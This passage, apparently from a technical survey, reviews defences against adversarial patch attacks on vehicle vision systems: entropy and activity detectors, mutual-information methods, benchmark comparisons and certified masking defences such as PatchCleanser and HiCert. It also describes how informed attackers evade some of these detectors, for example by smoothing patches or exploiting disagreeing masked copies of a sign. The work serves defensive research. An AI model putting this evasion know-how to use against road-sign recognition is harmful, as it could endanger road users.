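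The construction can be used to check published results. It needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing time. An impressive detector should therefore be as surprising as the classifier it implies. He took 14 published detectors and calculated how robust the corresponding classifiers would be. Twelve of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

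Lee and colleagues' detector is one of the 12. Its reported results amount to at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 20/255, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defence. That implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255, but the best available reached 59%. Feature squeezing fails the check by a smaller margin, since its results imply 67% accuracy on ImageNet and the best available classifier reached 54%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, so stronger attacks would probably have lowered their figures. The 2026 results for confidence and Mahalanobis distance support this.

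Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier passes the check comfortably. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, nearly all the attacks fooled the classifier and the verifier failed to detect 57% of those, so the pair was robust for at most about 43% of images. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was robust for about 79% at ε = 4/255. By the converse theorem, a search with unlimited computation could turn that classifier into a detector that is robust for about 79% at 8/255. The verifier, which needs only one extra run of a network, falls well short of this. Better practical detectors may therefore exist, but they would require progress on robust classifiers or a much faster search.

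### Patches and evidence from more than one image

The proof depends on the triangle inequality, which does not hold for patches. Suppose x̂ differs from x by one patch in the top left corner, and x′ differs from x̂ by one patch in the bottom right. Then x and x′ differ in two separate places. A guarantee of robustness against any single patch does not cover x′, so the second step of the construction may return a wrong label. Tramèr notes this limit and lists patches as an open problem.

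Counting altered pixels regardless of position would restore the triangle inequality. Under the theorem, a detector for changes to any 1,000 pixels would then imply a classifier that withstands changes to any 500. But a patch defence only has to handle altered pixels that are close together, and the theorem does not limit how much it can gain from this. The theorem also does not guarantee that a particular patch detector withstands an informed attacker.

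The definition of robustness is also strict, because it counts the defence as failing on an image if any change within the limit fools it, even a change that no printer could reproduce or that works from only one position on the road. A roadside attacker needs a pattern that fools both the network and the anomaly detector as the vehicle approaches over many metres. This may be considerably harder than fooling them in a single digital image, but none of the tests with informed attackers described here measured it.

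The theorem also applies only to systems that judge one image at a time. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a group of images together. It compares the features of recent images with those of a clean reference set to test whether both groups could have come from the same source. To set the threshold, it pools the two groups, divides them at random many times and calculates the score for each division. If both groups are clean, the score for the original groups should look like one of these random scores, so the method can hold the false alarm rate at a chosen level.

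Earlier tests of this kind mainly compared the average features of the two groups, and they needed many images. In one experiment, such a test detected 91% of groups of 100 attacked images but 59% of groups of 20. USAD also compares how widely the features spread and how they respond to added noise. With these measures, it detected nearly every group of ten attacked images at ε = 4/255. Zhou and colleagues report that it also remained effective against an attack designed with knowledge of the method.

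A car records ten frames in half a second, which is enough for a group, but the method guarantees its false alarm rate only if clean groups resemble random samples from the reference set. Ten consecutive frames of one street resemble each other far more than they resemble a varied collection of road scenes, so a clean drive could easily trigger the alarm. Zhou and colleagues point out that harmless changes in the images can have this effect, and entering a tunnel or driving into fog would be such a change. A test for vehicles would have to compare each frame with a prediction based on the preceding frames.

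## Finding the adversarial patch in the image

A patch attack has to fit within one region of the scene. If a defence can find and cover that region, the vision system can still work from the rest of the image. Some defences look for textures typical of patches, while others look for a resemblance to known patches or an unusual effect on the network's internal activity. Their developers tested them mainly on general photographs and pictures of pedestrians, not on road signs in particular.

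### Texture, known patches and internal activity

Optimised patches often look like coloured noise. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, measure this by calculating the entropy of a small window that moves across the image:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of pixels in the window with brightness k. A window of uniform brightness has an entropy of 0, and one in which all 256 brightness values are equally common has an entropy of 8. When the team optimised a patch from a uniform starting image, its entropy soon rose above that of an average photograph and approached that of random noise.

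Forests and city streets also have high entropy, so no single threshold suits every picture. Jedi sets a threshold for each image using the mean and spread of entropy in clean photographs, adjusted for the current scene. It discards scattered spots above the threshold, which usually lie along the edges of ordinary objects, and a small autoencoder expands the remaining spots into the full shape of a patch. In three tests with noise-like patches, the result overlapped the true patch with an intersection over union above 0.5 in 87% to 93% of cases, compared with 39% for natural-looking patches.

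In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a network, the segmenter, to recognise patches for their defence, SAC. The segmenter estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch and marks pixels whose probability exceeds 0.5. They trained it first on patches made to fool an object detector, then on patches made to fool the segmenter itself.

The marked area can have gaps that leave parts of the patch visible. SAC fills them by assuming that the patch is a square. If d is the number of pixels on which two masks differ, SAC covers every square Q of side s for which

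d(M, Q) / s² ≤ γ,

where M is the segmenter's mask and γ is the tolerated error. If M differs from the true patch in no more than γs² pixels, the true patch is itself one of these squares, so SAC covers it completely. With γ = 0.3, the segmenter could get 3,000 pixels wrong on a patch of 100 by 100. An attacker who causes more errors than that escapes the guarantee.

On COCO, a patch of this size reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 49.0% to 14.4%, and SAC restored it to 45.0%. When Liu and colleagues attacked SAC along with the detector, mAP was still 44.0%, but it was only 18.7% for a version without the second stage of training and the shape completion. They also tested SAC on 138 photographs of printed patches designed to make a detector report a particular object. The attack worked in 11 photographs (7.97%) without SAC and in 3 (2.17%) with it. These counts are small, so the test is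 weak evidence about printed patches in general.

Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, describe another trained defence, NAPGuard. It is a version of the object detector YOLOv5 that detects only adversarial patches. Its training emphasises the fine detail that makes patches effective, and a filter suppresses features typical of natural images.

SpaNN examines activity in the first convolutional layer of the defended network rather than the patch's appearance. A patch tends to produce a dense cluster of strong activity in that layer. An earlier detector, Themis, looked for areas where many positions exceeded a fixed share of the maximum activity. *Saliuitl* (2025) identifies such fixed thresholds as a weakness of many patch defences, and an attacker who knows the threshold can adjust a patch to stay below it.

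SpaNN uses 20 thresholds, from 0% to 95% of the maximum. For each, it records how many positions exceed the threshold, how many clusters they form, and the average and spread of the distances within clusters. A small network then predicts from these 80 numbers whether the image contains a patch.

Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN on noise-like patches and tested it with a natural-looking one. On INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, SpaNN correctly classified 90% of a mix of clean and successfully attacked images, compared with 69% for Jedi and 66% for NAPGuard. This is encouraging evidence that internal activity reveals unfamiliar patches, although each patch filled a fifth of the box around a person, which is large for a sticker.

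### Alarm, masking or repainting

SpaNN only raises an alarm, but it can do so even before the patch affects the detector, which could warn the car as it approaches the patch.

Other defences try to recover the correct answer. SAC paints the marked area black and then runs the object detector. Jedi repaints the area from the edges inwards with weighted averages of the surrounding pixels. Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and repainted areas across nine defences and found that this choice mattered much less than how well the rest of the defence worked.

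Masking a patch on a shirt leaves the head and legs visible, so a detector can often still recognise the person. On a speed limit sign, the patch may cover a digit, and repainting the area can produce a plausible surface but cannot recover the digit.

### PatchBlock step by step

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence designed for small on-board computers. It runs on the CPU while the GPU runs the neural network, and it needs no training on patches.

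PatchBlock first cuts the image into overlapping chunks with a moving window, usually 50 pixels wide. It then compares each chunk with its neighbours by calculating their mutual information,

I(P; N) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))],

where p(a, b) is how often brightness a in the chunk occurs together with brightness b in the neighbouring area. The value is 0 if one area provides no information about the other. Comparing chunks only with their neighbours, instead of with the whole image, cut the time for this step from 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

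An isolation forest then looks for outliers. This is a set of decision trees that keep dividing the data, each time at one value of one feature, until every item stands alone. Unusual items need fewer cuts, so a short path through the trees gives a high anomaly score. A standard isolation forest cuts at random. PatchBlock looks for the cut with the highest separation,

S = |m₁ − m₂| · V / (V₁ + V₂),

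where m₁ and m₂ are the means on the two sides of the cut, V₁ and V₂ are their variances, and V is the variance of all the values together. Suppose four chunks have the values 1, 2, 3 and 10. A cut between 3 and 10 gives S = 8 · 12.5 / 0.67, or about 150, while the other two possible cuts give about 4 and 5. The first cut therefore isolates the odd chunk. The algorithm also saves time by skipping values that are unlikely to give a good cut.

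PatchBlock selects the 1% of chunks with the highest anomaly scores and simplifies them by singular value decomposition. This method writes a chunk as a sum of simple patterns,

chunk = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which each pattern is the product of a column uᵢ and a row vᵢᵀ, and the weights σᵢ run from largest to smallest. PatchBlock keeps the leading patterns, which hold 85% to 90% of the information, and drops the rest. A smooth surface changes little, but a patch loses much of the fine detail on which it depends. The simplified chunks then go back into the image.

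Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured these results on a Jetson Orin. The percentages are classification accuracy on ImageNet and average precision for pedestrians:

| Images and network | Clean | With patch | With patch and PatchBlock | PatchBlock's time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 77.3% | 0.6% | 64.8% | 0.21 s |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 3.0% | 68.0% | 0.20 s |
| ImageNet, Vision Transformer | 84.4% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 0.20 s |
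| INRIA, YOLOv4 | 100% | 14.3% | 92.9% | 0.78 s |

The pedestrian result may come from a very small sample, since 14.3% and 92.9% match 2 out of 14 and 13 out of 14. On the smaller Orin Nano, PatchBlock took about 0.32 seconds per ImageNet image and 1.38 seconds per pedestrian image. Using both processors at once keeps the graphics processor busy, but each frame still has to wait for PatchBlock to finish. A car at 40 km/h travels nearly nine metres in 0.78 seconds.

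Because PatchBlock always selects a fixed share of the chunks, it alters part of every image, even those without a patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the loss on clean images minimal but give no separate figure for it. They also assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they tested patches from standard attacks that do not take it into account.

### Searching around weak detections

A small patch has little effect on statistics calculated over a whole street scene. In *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) therefore lower the detector's confidence threshold to 0.1 and examine each resulting box separately instead of the whole image. Their defence, APEX, works because a hiding attack seldom reduces the detector's confidence to zero.

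Inside each box, APEX makes two maps. The first shows where mutual information between neighbouring areas is unusual after blurring, because blurring fades natural texture but leaves a patch's blocks of colour visible. Wang, Ni and colleagues expect mutual information to fall at a patch, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues found unusually high values there. The two teams calculate it differently, so whether it rises or falls may depend on the method. The second map marks abrupt changes in the direction and strength of edges.

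APEX combines the maps and uses Segment Anything, a general segmentation network, to divide the picture into regions. It treats a region as a patch if the suspicious area covers more than 70% of it. Another network then repaints the region.

The table shows how often each defence's mask matched the true patch. The first row is for a noise-like patch and the other two are for natural-looking ones. PAD, a defence from 2024, looks for areas that do not fit their surroundings and also uses Segment Anything:

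| Patch | SAC | Jedi | PAD | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 37.8% | 48.2% | 68.9% | 82.4% |
| GNAP | 9.6% | 8.5% | 48.2% | 71.3% |
| LAP | 1.4% | 5.7% | 40.0% | 62.3% |

APEX also marked harmless areas. Wang, Ni and colleagues counted a false alarm if the wrongly marked area exceeded a set share of the picture. The false alarm rate was 5.6% with AdvPatch, 11.5% with a natural-looking patch and 19.5% with a patch for infrared cameras. Without the edge map, these rates rose to between 24% and 36%.

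APEX was also tested on photographs of people carrying a printed patch 28 cm wide. At one metre, the patch hid the person from YOLOv3 in 29.7% of cases without a defence or with SAC, 4.7% with Jedi and 3.7% with APEX. The patch was weak even without a defence, so the test does not show how well APEX would work against a more effective one. APEX also currently needs several seconds per image.

An attack that pushes an object's confidence below 0.1 would leave APEX with no box to search. When Wang, Ni and colleagues tried interfering with the boxes and with each of the two maps, detection after the defence was only slightly worse than with an ordinary patch.

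### The same attacks for every defence

Published results are hard to compare because each team chose its own patches, detectors and rival defences. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing eleven defences, two of which come with a proof, on the same 94 patches. They made the patches with 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors, and pasted them into photographs of people. For hiding attacks, they optimised the patches against the object detector under test but not against the defence.

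The table gives average precision for people, averaged over the detectors, for the nine defences without a proof. LGS is the gradient-smoothing method from 2019, modified to cover suspicious areas like the others:

| Defence | What it looks for | With patches | Without patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | 92.7% |
| NutNet | Areas that an autoencoder rebuilds badly | 76.5% | 89.4% |
| PAD | Areas that do not fit their surroundings | 76.1% | 91.4% |
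| NAPGuard | Known patches | 75.9% | 92.7% |
| LGS | Strong local contrast | 71.6% | 86.6% |
| Ad-YOLO | Known patches, as an extra class in YOLO | 63.1% | 92.7% |
| SAC | Known patches | 60.9% | 92.7% |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9% | 87.9% |
| Zmask | Unusually strong internal activity | 56.7% | 91.0% |
| DIFFender | Differences from images made by a generative network | 56.2% | 86.6% |

SAC and Jedi both did better than LGS in their developers' own tests. Here LGS beats both by more than ten percentage points, although covering the suspicious area instead of smoothing it may have helped LGS.

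Zheng and colleagues also found that NAPGuard marked patches most precisely, but NutNet, whose masks were only average, left attackers with the lowest success rate. A rough mask may disable a patch if it covers the right part, and a precise one can fail if it leaves enough of the pattern visible. Tests that measure only how many patches a defence finds can therefore rank defences wrongly.

The order changes again with the type of patch. The next table gives average precision for two noise-like patches and two that look like pictures of dogs:

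| Patch | Undefended | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-like, T-SEA | 36.6% | 48.8% | 79.2% | 73.6% | 68.0% |
| Noise-like, AdvPatch | 33.9% | 52.4% | 74.4% | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| Dog, GNAP | 73.5% | 73.5% | 81.3% | 83.2% | 80.5% |
| Dog, DM-NAP | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.0% | 84.6% | 81.3% |

SAC has practically no effect on the dog patches. NAPGuard, which was designed for natural-looking patches, outperforms the other defences on both noise-like patches but recovers less than three points on the second dog patch. However, the dog patches do much less damage to an undefended detector, so an attacker who wants a patch to look natural currently has to accept a weaker attack.

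### Unfamiliar patches

Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine, high-contrast detail between natural-looking patches and others, although a lack of such detail is a common explanation for these failures. They then compared the patches using features from a standard image network. Most noise-like patches had similar features, while the natural-looking patches had features further from that group. One noise-like patch was also far from the group, and NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO missed it too. This suggests that trained defences miss patches because they are unfamiliar, whether or not they look natural.

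NAPGuard, which was trained on rectangular patches and marks them with rectangular boxes, also did worse on some irregularly shaped ones. In Wu and colleagues' comparison with AdROD, a network trained to remove patches also left the stop-sign patches fully effective.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026) measured the effect of unfamiliarity in *The Unseen Adversaries*. They applied ten patches to photographs from ImageNet and COCO, producing 40,000 patched images alongside 4,000 clean ones. A standard network extracted features from each image, and a simple classifier used them to label the image as patched or clean.

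When the training and test images contained the same patch, the best combination of network and classifier was right 99.3% of the time on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. Kumar and Agarwal then trained the classifier on one patch and tested it on the other nine. The best accuracy fell to 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet, and it came from a different network and classifier, because those that had done best on patches seen in training lost the most. Adding camera-like noise to the test images lowered accuracy by another five to six points. These accuracies combine missed patches and false alarms, so they do not show the false alarm rate separately.

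A manufacturer would train on more than one patch, and variety helps. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a large part of their collection and tested it on two attack methods they left out. Average precision rose from 4% to 71% on the first and from 34% to 64% on the second. NAPGuard improved by about 21 points on each. Retraining NAPGuard on a smaller collection of real photographs made it worse on both. A broad training set can therefore cover some new patches, but a defender cannot know in advance which ones it leaves out.

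An attacker who knows the defence can search for a patch that it misses. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack that SAC had withstood in its developers' tests, it got past SAC easily. They defeated LGS by making the patch smoother. Jedi held up better, because lowering a patch's entropy also weakened the attack, as Tarchoun and colleagues had found. PAD was also hard to defeat, though perhaps only because its segmentation network masks the gradient.

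Victorica and colleagues optimised patches to both fool a detector and evade SpaNN. Giving more weight to evasion weakened the patches' effect on the detector faster than it lowered SpaNN's detection rate. The same patches reduced Jedi's detection rate well below the rate its developers had reported for informed attackers, even though the patches were not designed to evade Jedi. High entropy is therefore probably less essential to an effective patch than the earlier tests suggested.

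### When the defence covers something harmless

The last column of Zheng and colleagues' first table shows how each defence affected performance on clean photographs. The three defences trained on known patches caused almost no loss, because ordinary scenes contain little that resembles those patches, but the same selectivity makes them miss unfamiliar ones. Jedi and LGS, which look for general properties of texture, lowered performance by about five and six points respectively.

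Some of these errors hide things the car needs to see. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, PAD covered the patches but often mistook people for patches and covered them too. It had been one of the best defences on digital images, but many others did better on these photographs. Wang, Ni and colleagues saw the same problem with PAD. Their own system had a false alarm rate of 27.5% on abstract paintings, partly because irregular brushstrokes resemble the texture of patches. Roadside murals and advertisements could cause similar mistakes.

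Traffic signs are at particular risk of being mistaken for patches because they are small, flat, printed objects with sharp edges and colours that stand out. Covering a real sign has the same result as a successful hiding attack. A maintenance crew's sticker could cause this by accident, and an attacker might cause it deliberately with a noisy sticker that doesn't affect the detector but makes the defence cover the sign. None of these studies tested that, and their figures for clean images cover people or all objects together, so it is unknown how often these defences hide real signs.

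One way to reduce the damage is to search for a patch only after the detector's output has changed suspiciously. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) does this with a system called ADAV, which compares the detector's raw output with its output from half a second earlier. The mean squared difference between the two averaged 25.5 in ordinary driving video and rose to 46.9 when a patch had appeared in between.

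If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV calculates which pixels contributed most to it. It adds up their contributions in each 20-by-20-pixel square and covers the squares whose totals are far above the median for that image. A poster that does not disturb the detector should therefore stay visible. ADAV then runs the detector again and stores the corrected output for later comparisons.

Mu tested ADAV on 100 dashcam videos, each in two versions, one clean and one with a moving patch added digitally. For large patches, ADAV flagged 95% of the attacked frames, and 83% of its alarms were correct. Together with the overall accuracy of 88%, these figures imply that it flagged nearly one clean frame in five. A false alarm need not do harm, because the second step may find no square to cover. With ADAV, mAP on clean video fell only from 0.46 to 0.44. On attacked video it rose from 0.22 to 0.36,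 recovering a little over half of the mAP lost to the patch.

ADAV flagged only 52% of frames with smaller patches. Mu considers smaller patches less important because they have a weaker effect, but a roadside patch also starts out small in the frame. ADAV assumes that the first half-second of video is clean and treats every later unflagged frame as clean. A patch that takes effect gradually could therefore influence the stored outputs before the difference becomes large enough to trigger an alarm.

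## Guaranteed detection by voting over masked copies

Masking defences make copies of an image, each with a different region covered, run the same network on every copy and compare the labels. The different masks make an ensemble out of a single network. These defences don't have to find the adversarial patch, whereas a defence that does will fail if it relies on the wrong clues.

If the masks are large and numerous enough, at least one will cover the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. For many images, designers can then prove that no patch up to an assumed size can cause a wrong label without raising an alarm. Researchers call this certified detection. The certified rate is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the proof holds.

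### Why a wrong label cannot be unanimous

Let x be the clean image, x′ the same image with a patch, and y the right label. The proof has five steps:

1. The designers choose the masks so that at least one of them completely covers any patch of the assumed size, wherever it is. Call the mask that covers this particular patch M.
2. The images x and x′ differ only inside the patch. Once M covers that region, the two masked copies are identical, pixel for pixel.
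3. The network gives identical inputs identical labels. The copy of x′ under M therefore has the same label that the copy of x under M had before the attack.
4. Suppose the network labels every masked copy of the clean image correctly. Then the copy of x′ under M still has the label y.
5. The masked copies of x′ therefore cannot all have the same wrong label. Either they all have the label y, or they disagree and the system raises an alarm.

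The system does not have to identify which mask is M. Unlike AdROD, it also does not depend on secrecy, because an attacker who knows the network, the masks and the voting rule still cannot change what M covers.

The weak point is that designers can check the condition in step 4 only on clean images whose correct label they know. A sign on the road may already carry a patch, so the car's system cannot check whether the clean sign would have met the condition. The certified rate on a test set is therefore an estimate of the share of road signs the proof would cover.

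### Counting the masks

In a 6 by 6 pixel image with a 2 by 2 patch, masks the same size as the patch have to go in every possible position, 5 across and 5 down, which takes 25 masks. Masks of 3 by 3 pixels can move two pixels at a time, except for a shorter last step at the edge. They start at pixels 0, 2 and 3 in each direction, so 9 masks are enough.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, give the general rule. For a patch of width p and a step of s pixels, the mask must have a width of

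w = p + s − 1,

and an image of width n needs ⌈(n − w)/s⌉ + 1 positions in each direction, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch of 32 pixels, which is 2% of the area, a step of 33 gives masks 64 pixels wide in 6 positions each way. That makes 36 masks. Masks no larger than the patch would need 193 positions each way, or 37,249 masks.

The saving requires larger masks. Each of the 36 masks hides four times the area of the patch, which makes it more likely to hide something the network needs to recognise the object.

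### Minority Reports and PatchGuard++

In *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), McCoyd, Park and colleagues slid a 7-by-7-pixel mask one pixel at a time over 28-by-28-pixel images, which produced 22 by 22 labels per image. They assumed a patch of at most 5 by 5 pixels. Since the mask is two pixels wider and taller than that, nine neighbouring positions hide the patch completely, and the attacker cannot influence the labels they produce.

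The nine positions help reduce false alarms. A block of 3 by 3 neighbouring labels counts only if all nine match, and the defence raises an alarm only if two blocks support different labels, so a stray error on a clean image has no effect. The full version drops the lowest of the network's confidence values in each block, averages the rest and counts the block if the average exceeds a threshold. An image is certified only if every block supports the right label, because an attacker could otherwise place the patch where a block is undecided.

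On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, the results depended heavily on the threshold. At one setting, the system labelled 92.4% of clean images correctly without raising an alarm, but its certified rate was only 43.8%. Another setting raised the certified rate to 77.6%, but only 78.8% of clean images then got the right label and no alarm. The network alone labelled 92.5% of clean images correctly, so most of that loss must come from false alarms. McCoyd and colleagues also had to train the network on partly covered images, because the defence hardly worked otherwise.

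A CIFAR-10 image needs 676 runs of the network under this scheme, and larger photographs need far more. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, reduce the computation by masking the network's features instead of the image's pixels. Each feature in their network depends on only a 33-by-33-pixel region of the image, so a patch can alter only the features near it. The system computes the features once, masks one group of them after another, and repeats only the final step, which turns features into a label and takes little computation. Xiang and Mittal estimate that Minority Reports needs 100 times as much computation as their method.

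With a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchGuard++ had a certified rate of 91.8% on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. On the full 1,000 classes, the rate was 39.0% at a setting where 60.9% of clean images were labelled correctly without an alarm. A more sensitive setting raised the certified rate to 45.4% but lowered the share of clean images labelled correctly without an alarm to 56.1%. Ordinary networks label more than 80% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but a network that examines small pieces separately makes little use of an object's overall shape.

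### Stickers on traffic signs

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) avoids this loss by using a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into blocks and combines information across them. The system masks blocks by making the network ignore them. Transformers still classify well when blocks are missing, and PatchCensor reached a certified rate of 67.2% on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, without retraining.

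Huang and colleagues also tested it on GTSRB signs, after retraining the network on signs with missing blocks. The second column of the table converts the patch size into the width of a sticker on a 75 cm sign, assuming that the sign fills the width of the image:

| Patch area | Width on a 75 cm sign | Certified rate | Clean signs that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 cm | 83.1% | 16% |
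| 2% | 11 cm | 70.3% | 29% |
| 8.2% | 21 cm | 49.3% | 50% |
| 25% | 38 cm | 28.3% | 71% |

A summary table in the paper also gives a certified rate of 83.7% for the 2% patch, which contradicts the paper's detailed results. Another group's later comparison uses the lower figure.

For large patches, these rates are worse than on ImageNet, although distinguishing 43 kinds of sign is much easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the sign fills most of its picture, so a mask nearly always hides part of it. If the mask covers a digit of a speed limit, the network cannot determine it from the surroundings. Without retraining, the certified rate for the 2% patch was only 40.9%.

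The last column shows the more serious obstacle for a car. The network read 96% to 98% of the clean signs correctly, but a single masked copy that is read differently is enough to raise an alarm. As a result, protecting against an 11 cm sticker caused alarms on more than one in four clean signs.

### Signs whose masked copies disagree without an attack

If the masked copies of a clean image already disagree, the condition in step 4 fails, and an attacker may be able to turn the disagreement into a unanimous wrong answer. Huang and colleagues found an ImageNet picture of a mud turtle that the network labelled correctly in 69 runs and as a terrapin, a similar animal, in the other 53. After they added a patch, all 122 runs gave "terrapin" and the defence did not detect the attack. The runs in which a mask hid the patch had already given "terrapin" before the attack.

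*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GTSRB in which the network reads a 50 km/h sign correctly but reads some of its masked copies as 100 km/h. An attacker who places the patch under one of those masks only has to change the labels of the other copies to 100 km/h to make the vote unanimous.

In digital tests with a 2% patch, the attack produced an undetected wrong label for more than a quarter of the GTSRB signs whose masked copies disagreed, and for almost all such ImageNet images.

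HiCert uses the network's confidence as well as its labels. When a mask hides an important part of an object and the network mislabels what remains, its confidence is often low. HiCert certifies an image if every wrongly labelled masked copy has a confidence below a threshold τ. While the vehicle is driving, HiCert raises an alarm if any masked copy has a different label from the whole image, or if any copy with the same label has a confidence below τ.

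The proof again starts from the masked copy that hides the patch. The attack cannot change this copy. Suppose the attacked image receives a wrong label. If the masked copy has the right label, the two labels differ, which triggers the alarm. If the copy has a wrong label, its confidence is below τ, as it was before the attack. Its label then either differs from that of the whole image or matches it with low confidence, and both trigger the alarm. In the speed-limit example, a masked copy read as 100 km/h with 60% confidence would trigger the alarm if τ were 0.8.

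The next table compares HiCert with the simple rule that any disagreement raises an alarm, using the same network and a 2% patch. False alarms are given as a share of the clean images that the network labels correctly:

| Rule | GTSRB, certified | GTSRB, false alarms | ImageNet, certified | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 74.3% | 24% | 69.3% | 16% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 80.7% | 29% | 77.9% | 26% |
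| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 91.7% | 45% | 82.0% | 49% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 96.6% | 59% | 82.4% | 83% |

Zhou and colleagues report false alarms only for ImageNet, but the GTSRB figures can be derived from their other results. HiCert raises an alarm on a correctly read sign unless every masked copy has the right label with a confidence of at least τ. The signs that meet this condition are the same ones that the PatchGuard++ rule certifies at that threshold, and the paper gives their share.

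At τ = 0.9, HiCert certifies nearly every sign that the network reads correctly (97.5%), but it also raises an alarm at most of those signs without an attack. At τ = 1 it would flag every image and certify all of them, so a certified detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. For signs, τ = 0.5 looks like the better trade-off, with six points more protection than the simple rule and five points more false alarms, but a 29% false alarm rate is still far too high for a system that brakes at every alarm.

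### Recovering the label with a second round of masks

Even with a perfect alarm, an attacker can make the car reject a sign, and a driverless car has no human to identify the sign instead. PatchCleanser therefore tries to recover the right label. It first labels all 36 masked copies and outputs the label if they agree. If they disagree, it treats the most common label as the majority and adds each of the 36 masks, one at a time, to every copy with a different label. If all the twice-masked versions of a copy keep that copy's label, the system outputs that label. If no differing copy passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

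The guarantee requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. Suppose an attacker has put a patch on a stop sign, and the network labels most of the masked copies "80 km/h". It still labels the copy in which a mask hides the patch "stop". Adding any second mask to that copy gives the same image as placing both masks on the clean sign, which the network labels correctly, so the copy passes the test.

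A differing copy with a wrong label cannot pass. It must still contain at least part of the patch, since the network would otherwise have labelled it correctly. One of the second masks covers the patch and changes the label back to "stop". The majority label is output only when no differing copy passes. It must also be right, because if it were wrong, the "stop" copy would have been among those tested and would have passed.

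Detection requires the network to classify the image correctly with one mask applied, while recovery requires it to do so with two. This trade-off is similar to the one in Tramèr's theorem.

On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the methods compare as follows:

| Defence | What it guarantees | Clean images with the right label and no alarm | Certified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | Right label or alarm | 60.9% | 39.0% |
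| PatchCensor | Right label or alarm | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | Right label or alarm | 42.4% | 82.0% |
| PatchCleanser | Right label | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The rows use different networks, so small gaps between them mean little. But PatchCleanser gives the stronger guarantee and lowers its network's accuracy on clean images by only about one percentage point. For a patch covering a quarter of the image, PatchCleanser's certified rate fell to 20.5%. Xiang and colleagues tested it on six datasets, none of which contained traffic signs, and PatchCensor's results suggest that signs would be harder.

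The method is also slow. With 36 masks, classifying an image took 672 milliseconds on average, and an image on which all the copies disagree would need 1,296 runs of the network. A version with far fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified rate was 44.3%.

### Finding objects behind half-covered images

All these methods classify an image of a single object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) extends masking to defend object detectors against attacks that hide objects. The system draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, covering a different side of the line each time. With k lines in each direction, this takes 4k runs, plus one on the full image.

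Any line that does not cross the patch leaves one side of the image without it. If enough of the object lies on that side, the detector can still find it. ObjectSeeker therefore needs no assumption about the patch's size or shape while the vehicle is driving, unlike the defences for classifiers. Calculating a certified rate does require specifying the patch.

The half-images produce many partial boxes around the same object. ObjectSeeker discards such a box if a box with the same label from the full image covers more than a share τ of it, and merges the remaining ones. An attacker might exploit this step by creating a misplaced box in the full image, just to get rid of the honest one. The proof shows that the damage is limited. If b is the honest box and g the true outline of the object, any box that replaces b must cover at least

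(τ · |b| − |b outside g|) / |g|

of the object, where |·| denotes area. Suppose b covers 60% of a stop sign and nothing else, and τ is 0.8. The replacement then covers at least 0.8 · 0.6 = 48% of the sign, and it has the label "stop sign". An object counts as certified if this share exceeds a chosen minimum for every position of the patch.

This guarantees that the car detects a stop sign, but not that it locates the sign precisely, since a far larger box would also satisfy the formula. ObjectSeeker also keeps every box from the full image, so, like AdROD, it passes on detections of objects that aren't there.

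DetectorGuard, the best earlier method with a proof, could certify only about 10% of the objects in COCO, even for a patch covering 1% of the image and placed far from the object. Xiang and colleagues report certified rates two to six times as high, a gain of 10 to 40 percentage points, on COCO and two other datasets, one of them of street scenes. Even a 40-point gain would leave about half of the objects in COCO without a guarantee. Performance on clean images fell by about one percentage point.

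Small signs with a sticker on them are the hardest case. A 75 cm sign 30 metres away is 25 pixels wide if the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. In a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, ten vertical lines are 117 pixels apart and ten horizontal lines are 66 pixels apart, so about half of all signs of that size have no line through them. For those signs, every half-image contains either the whole sign with its sticker or none of the sign, so masking achieves nothing. More lines would help, but each additional pair requires four more runs per frame.

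### Patches that break the assumptions

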